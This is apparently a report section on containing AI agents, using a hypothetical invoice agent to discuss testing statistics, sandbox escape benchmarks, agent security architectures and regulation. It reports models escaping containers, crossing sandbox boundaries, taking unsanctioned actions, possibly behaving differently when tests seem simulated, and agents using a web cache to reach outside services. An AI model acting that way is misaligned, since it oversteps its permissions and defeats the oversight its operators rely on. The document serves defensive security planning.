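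Rates can also be higher when a test is designed to provoke failures. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to elicit bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, whereas at AISI it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). A company can't use either percentage to predict how often its invoice-processing agent would do harm. It needs tests with its own tasks, model and permissions.

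### What a clean test can show

Suppose the company runs its own test and nothing goes wrong. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of *n* clean runs would have been less than 5%.

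| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | What the bound allows at 500 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | About 2.5% | 12 failures a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Three failures every two days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One failure every 20 days |
| 3 million | One in a million | One failure every five and a half years |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If AISI's 122 runs had all been clean, they would have excluded only rates above about 2.5%. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the invoice company would need about three million clean runs, which would take more than 16 years at its normal pace.

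One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Fixing the cause changes the system, so the company should then start counting again.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the company's checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic's July review shows that even a deliberate search can miss a serious case.

Independence is harder to achieve, because runs that share a configuration may all succeed or fail for the same reason. 122 such runs can therefore provide much less evidence than 122 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05 between runs, the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives about 17 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 17%. Varying the invoices, suppliers and starting conditions helps, but no number of runs on a correctly configured machine can reveal a configuration mistake on another.

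The calculation assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, so it is invalid against an adversary. Suppose one wording in a million gets a false invoice past every check. A random sample of 122 emails will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every email. Changing the model also invalidates the result, because the new model may take routes that the old one never took. The company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, and include people or agents who try to defeat the controls.

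### Sandbox escape benchmarks

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly new models can change such results. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, puts an agent in a container inside a virtual machine and tells it to break out of the container. An agent that succeeds can read a file in the virtual machine but is still isolated from the real host. Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness, from a careless setting to a kernel flaw, and is rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty.

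GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts the sandbox had stopped responding, so those failures aren't evidence that the sandbox could contain the model.

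Some of the improvement may come from a larger token budget. Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models, and success generally increased with the budget. A model that fails with a small budget may therefore succeed with a larger one. Newer models aren't always better at escaping, though. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts overall, compared with 50% for GPT-5.

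The researchers made configuration mistakes too. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the file, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes, but their mistakes show that even specialists in containment can overlook ways to bypass it.

The results don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the agents. The benchmark also covers only containers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) noted in June that no equivalent benchmark existed for gVisor, Firecracker and similar systems. If the invoice company runs its scripts in microVMs, these success rates don't apply to it.

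The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups SandboxEscapeBench with five other works on escapes and risky behaviour. One of them, SandboxEval, checks a test environment for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. SandboxEval is closer to the check Anthropic and Irregular needed, because it tests the environment instead of the model's skill.

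Anthropic tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox, as distinct from whether they could, by simulating ordinary coding tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns that these rates depend on how it built the simulation, and that a model may act differently when it suspects the task is simulated.

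*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) points out that many benchmarks run their final checks in an environment the agent could modify, so the agent may be able to change its own result. The invoice company can avoid this by taking its results from the payment system and network logs. The paper assumes that containers and virtual machines enforce their configured boundaries, although it acknowledges that agents have escaped from containers and found new flaws in virtual machines. It also assumes that defensive programmes using AI will lead to patches for such flaws, but patches don't protect a company until it installs them.

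### What formal verification can prove

Since testing cannot establish very low failure rates, the company might try to prove that its agent will never obtain a certain permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no single method can settle this for every system.

They started with a table of permissions like Anderson's and added commands that change it. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or remove rights, or create or delete users and files. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. They asked whether a particular right could ever leak, given a starting table and a set of commands.

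Trying every sequence of commands may never give an answer, because the commands can keep adding rows and columns. A table that grows without limit can serve as a computer's memory, with the commands as its program. Harrison and his colleagues showed how to translate any program into commands that leak a right exactly when the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. An algorithm that could decide, for every system, whether rights leak would also solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

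The question can still be answered for some systems. If no command can create agents or resources, the table has a finite number of possible states. With two agents, three resources and two kinds of right, the table has six cells, each with four possible states. That makes 4,096 possible tables, which a computer can search almost instantly. Harrison and his colleagues also found an algorithm that answers the question for systems in which each command makes only one change.

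Agents that start other agents and pass on credentials resemble the harder case, because there may be no fixed limit on how many will exist. Attenuation can make the question easy to answer again. If an agent can receive a right only from one that already holds it, and no agent starts with the right to release payments, then no agent can ever gain that right, however many there are.

Designers of policy languages use similar restrictions. Amazon's Cedar, for example, has no loops, so a tool can translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and check all possible requests at once. The invoice company could use such a tool to prove that its policy never allows the agent to release a payment, which would be stronger evidence than any number of trial requests.

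The proof would cover only the written policy, not a payment system that doesn't check the policy or an old administrator token that bypasses it. According to Anthropic's prompt, there was no internet access, but the machines were online. The company still has to test the live system by trying to release one cent with the agent's real credential.

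## Redesigning a deployment and deciding how widely to use it

When the invoice agent fails a test, the company can often correct a setting or add a rule. Other failures come from the agent's basic design, and the company has to rebuild the agent, give it less to do, or accept the risk.

### What operating systems do that agents don't

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agents for nine standard protections. OpenClaw is the personal assistant described earlier. IronClaw reimplements it with security as the main goal, and Nanobot does a similar job with as little code as possible. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper.

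| Protection in an operating system | Counterpart in an agent | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to the hardware | A fixed set of tools that add-ons cannot replace | Add-ons can redirect trusted tools, even in NemoClaw |
| Process isolation | A separate context for each tool and user | None of the four has it |
| Sandboxing | Limits on the files and secrets that tools can reach | NemoClaw confines the whole agent; OpenClaw confines nothing by default |
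| Permissions for each application | Permissions for each add-on and task | IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | Limits on sites, services and message recipients | Only NemoClaw applies limits broadly |
| Programming languages that prevent memory errors | The same, for the harness | IronClaw's core uses one |
| A small core | A short main loop with few privileges | Nanobot's has under 6,000 lines |
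| Protected logs | Records the agent cannot change | Tools can overwrite most agents' logs |
| Separation of data from instructions | The same, within the context | Nobody has a reliable method |

The most important missing protection is process isolation. On an ordinary computer, each program has its own memory. If a user runs three programs in a row, the third receives only what the second passes on. In all four agents, tools used in sequence share the model's context, so the first tool's output can influence every later call. The researchers found no deliberate attempt to prevent this. Some separation happens by accident when an agent summarises a long context to save space. An invoice agent built this way would still have the text of a supplier's spreadsheet in its context when it called the payment system.

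Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks and counted each as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. For Nanobot, the researchers had switched on a sandbox that is off by default. In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's private data, and an outsider could make the agent message strangers.

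NemoClaw is a wrapper around OpenClaw, so comparing the two is close to a test of adding containment to an existing agent. The wrapper stopped five attacks, which targeted the agent's code, settings, stored secrets and access to arbitrary websites. Most of the 11 attacks that still worked took place inside the wrapper, between the agent's own users, tools and memory. A company that puts an existing agent in a sandbox can expect a similar result.

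A better model also helped, perhaps more than the researchers suggest when they attribute the weaknesses to the agents' architecture. They ran the main tests with an open-weight model. When they repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked against OpenClaw, although six still worked against IronClaw. They did little to adapt the attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

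The researchers suggest giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs. They consider this feasible but did not build it. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, is a related design. In the invoice agent, one component would read the email and pass only the amount and invoice number to the component that prepares payments. The agent would then be less likely to notice things it wasn't asked to look for, such as a remark in the email that the goods arrived damaged.

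Other improvements need no new research. Each of the four agents has only some of the nine protections, and the researchers argue that combining those already in use would make agents safer.

### OpenAI's rebuild

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted its research systems and then began to redesign them. On 20 July it required every workload in its research container service to run in a microVM, and at first it blocked all outbound network access from these workloads. It also blocked their access to the package store, which it later removed from the service.

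OpenAI's technical report lists the longer-term redesign under the heading "Changes made", but several of the items are unfinished. The table groups the items by how the report describes them.

| Area | In force | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines | |
| Network | High-risk workloads have no direct or indirect internet access apart from a cached service; the sandbox and the wider cluster enforce separate limits | Narrower access for other research work |
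| Supporting services | The research container service no longer uses the package store | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
| Monitoring | Monitors read models' reasoning during reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models | Coverage of every workload that uses tools; more sensors and tripwires |
| Shutdown | Staff whom an alert reaches can end the experiment | Tools to stop all evaluations of one type; automatic shutdown if nobody responds |
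| Testing | First assessments by existing security teams | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models |

The two layers of network control guard against an agent that takes over its sandbox, as two agents did with their virtual machines on 9 July. If an agent switches off the sandbox's limits, the cluster's limits still apply. But the second layer doesn't help if both layers allow traffic to the same vulnerable service, such as the package store that agents used in July. The redesign therefore has to treat supporting services as part of the boundary, and OpenAI had not finished that work when it published the report.

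The cached service also needs scrutiny, because a cache may allow agents to write to outside services as well as read from them. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other sites. OpenAI has since reduced access to the cache and allows live fetching only case by case.

The rebuild interrupted a lot of work. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. OpenAI reviews each workload before allowing it to run again, including lower-risk cyber evaluations. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings about the incident, but OpenAI has published no outside test of the new design.

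Anthropic's published changes are narrower. After its own incidents, it asked outside evaluators to verify that each sandbox is sealed and to monitor runs live. It partly loosened isolation in its desktop product, Cowork, by moving the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, because the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start.

### An order of work for an existing deployment

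The invoice company cannot stop everything and rebuild, so it needs to know what to do first. The most detailed official advice is the May 2026 guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in three other countries. It contains well over a hundred recommendations, grouped by stage of development but not ranked. For an agent that is already running, it makes sense to start with the steps that quickly reduce the largest possible loss:

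1. List every agent, with its owner, credentials and permitted actions. The guide recommends a registry that the company regularly compares with the agents actually running. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.
2. Remove permissions the agent doesn't need, starting with those that could do the most harm. If the agent can release payments but only has to prepare them, an administrator can correct this in minutes.
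3. Replace shared and permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is finished.
4. Move the rules and the logs to systems the agent cannot change. The guide says that a request to delete a log should wait for a person's approval.
5. Put high-risk agents in separate environments and restrict their network access.
6. Rehearse shutdown and recovery, including a return to an earlier version of the agent.
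7. Redesign how the agent handles outside text, which takes longest because it changes the agent itself.

For actions with moderate stakes, the guide suggests approval by several agents, with a person added only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weak because models often make the same mistakes, so three agents that agree may provide little more assurance than one. The guide gives sounder advice when it says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

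Common standards would make the third step easier, but they are still being developed. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration. The project should produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026).

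NIST (2026) has finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that existing standards such as OAuth assume each request comes from a single authenticated party, whereas an agent acts for somebody else. The invoice company can already give its agent a separate account and short-lived credentials. It should be more cautious about inventing its own format for passing authority between agents, since a standard may soon replace it.

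### What the changes cost

Narrow permissions remove some useful functions along with the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If its permissions expire after each task, someone has to renew them daily, which removes much of the benefit of automating the task. A service could renew them automatically, but it would also renew them for a hijacked agent.

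Stricter controls can also delay work. If a second person has to confirm every change of bank details and is away for a day, the supplier waits a day longer for payment. OpenAI warns that controls which hinder legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools. A clerk who pastes contracts into a personal chatbot account because the official agent keeps refusing bypasses all the company's protections. OpenAI therefore recommends that when a task is blocked, the system show the operator which control stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception.

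The engineering work depends mainly on the number of connected services. If one service takes an engineer three days to review, restrict and test, the invoice agent's five tools would take three weeks. A company with 200 connected services would need 600 working days, or more than two years of one engineer's time. It would have to start with the services where a mistake could do the most damage.

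Some old systems cannot issue narrow credentials. For example, the company's accounting program might have a single administrator login that can do everything. The company can put a small program in front of the accounting program that holds the login, never gives it to the agent, and accepts only requests to prepare a payment. The small program must be secure, and the accounting program must refuse all other connections, or the agent could bypass the small program. If the company cannot arrange this, the agent can write its payments to a file, which a clerk checks and imports.

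### Expanding in stages

In its summary of the guide, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The guide itself recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. OpenAI says that before each expansion, the deployer should document what could plausibly go wrong, what can influence the agent's decisions and which actions need approval. The deployer should also hold response drills before granting broad autonomy.

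For the invoice agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Worst financial loss | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Process last month's invoices without live credentials | None | Its drafts match the payments clerks made |
| Drafts | Prepare live payments for a person to release | None until a person releases a bad draft | Reviewers catch errors that the company plants |
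| Small payments | Release up to €200 each to registered suppliers | €25,000 a day | Shutdown and recovery drills succeed, and every payment has an explanation |
| All payments | Release up to €5,000 each to registered suppliers | €300,000 a day | |

The later stages can save less time than the earlier ones. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to process an invoice by hand, so a day's 500 invoices take almost 42 hours. If the agent prepares drafts and a clerk reviews each one for 33 seconds, the work falls to 4.6 hours. That saves about 37 hours, and letting the agent release every payment could save at most another 4.6.

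At €40 an hour, those 4.6 hours are worth about €46,000 a year. One bad day could cost €300,000, so releasing all payments is worthwhile only if such a day happens less than about once every six and a half years. By the rule of three, the company would need almost 20 years without a loss to show this from experience alone.

The small-payments stage saves more relative to its risk. If half the invoices are under €200, it saves about €23,000 a year and could lose up to €25,000 in a day, so it breaks even if that worst loss happens once every 13 months. In a little over three years, the company could gather enough evidence that the loss is no more frequent than this. Both calculations count only money and make the optimistic assumption that an attentive clerk would have prevented the loss.

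After any change of model, tool or data source, the company should move the agent back a stage until it has repeated the tests.

### Positions on wider deployment

Researchers and developers disagree about what to rely on most as agents take on more work. Wei and Xiong would rely mainly on authorisation, under a scheme that permits an agent to cause only specific effects for each task. If a service refuses everything else, it matters much less whether someone has misled the model. This works for actions that pass through a check, such as a payment, but not when an agent exploits a flaw in a package store, because it never requests permission. Narrower permissions would have slowed the agents inside Hugging Face, but could not have stopped the break-in.

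The UK AI Security Institute says that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It wrote this about test environments after explicit instructions had failed to restrain a model reliably. The argument applies equally to a business, which knows even less about how the developer trained the model. However, any boundary that allows useful work also allows some harm. An agent that has to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one, and no sandbox can distinguish that payment from a correct one. As models get better at finding flaws, a deployer who relied on containment alone would also have to keep narrowing the agent's job.

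OpenAI and Anthropic argue for both containment and alignment (training models to pursue what their developers and users intend). OpenAI's technical report says that no single control should be assumed fully robust. It traces part of the Hugging Face incident to training that rewarded models for probing their surroundings. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for intervening when such behaviour appears.

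Better training could make containment more effective by reducing how often agents attempt to cross a boundary. If a boundary fails once in 10,000 attempts, cutting attempts from a million to 10,000 reduces breaches from about 100 to about one. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, but if agents share their discoveries, one success can lead to many.

A deployer also has no good way to decide how far alignment can replace containment. Measured rates of misbehaviour vary several-fold with test design, and one false belief can mislead both a model and the monitor that reads its reasoning. Both companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in a position that lets deployment continue while work on alignment and containment catches up. Their argument may still be right, but a customer should set limits as if alignment were absent and treat it as extra protection.

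In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

The June alert at OpenAI supports the emphasis on organisations, because the monitoring worked and people decided to let the run continue. But a company can connect an agent to its bank in an afternoon, long before auditors, insurers or courts have adapted. Resilience also helps most with harm that people can repair, and does little for a supplier whose prices have already reached a competitor.

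None of these positions rules out an agent that prepares drafts, but they differ on one that can release payments. Wei and Xiong would ask whether the grant is narrow enough, and the AI Security Institute would ask whether the limits hold if the model ignores its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic would also want evidence about the model's behaviour. Kapoor and his colleagues would probably care more about whether the company, its bank and its suppliers could recover from a mistake. The invoice company has most control over how narrow the grant is and how well the limits are enforced, since it cannot retrain the model or reform the banking system.

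### Who can compel change

The joint guide is advisory, and NIST is working toward voluntary, industry-led standards for agents. But Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that compliance demands will grow. It cites US government procurement rules, the EU's AI Act and a new Chinese policy on agents, and advises companies to document how they reduced their risks.

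The European Commission has had binding powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

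The Commission may soon use these powers in response to the incidents described earlier. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

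The same article reports a dispute over whether the law applies to such testing, which some lawyers argue is covered by a research exemption. The argument looks stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If the exemption covers both, the Commission could regulate the models that companies sell but not the tests in which the most serious known incidents occurred.

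The powers over general-purpose models do not apply to the invoice company, which only uses a model. Its bank may have more influence over how it deploys the agent. JPMorgan Chase has refused to let outside agents act in customers' accounts. If the invoice company's bank did the same, the agent could only prepare drafts, however well the company had contained it.
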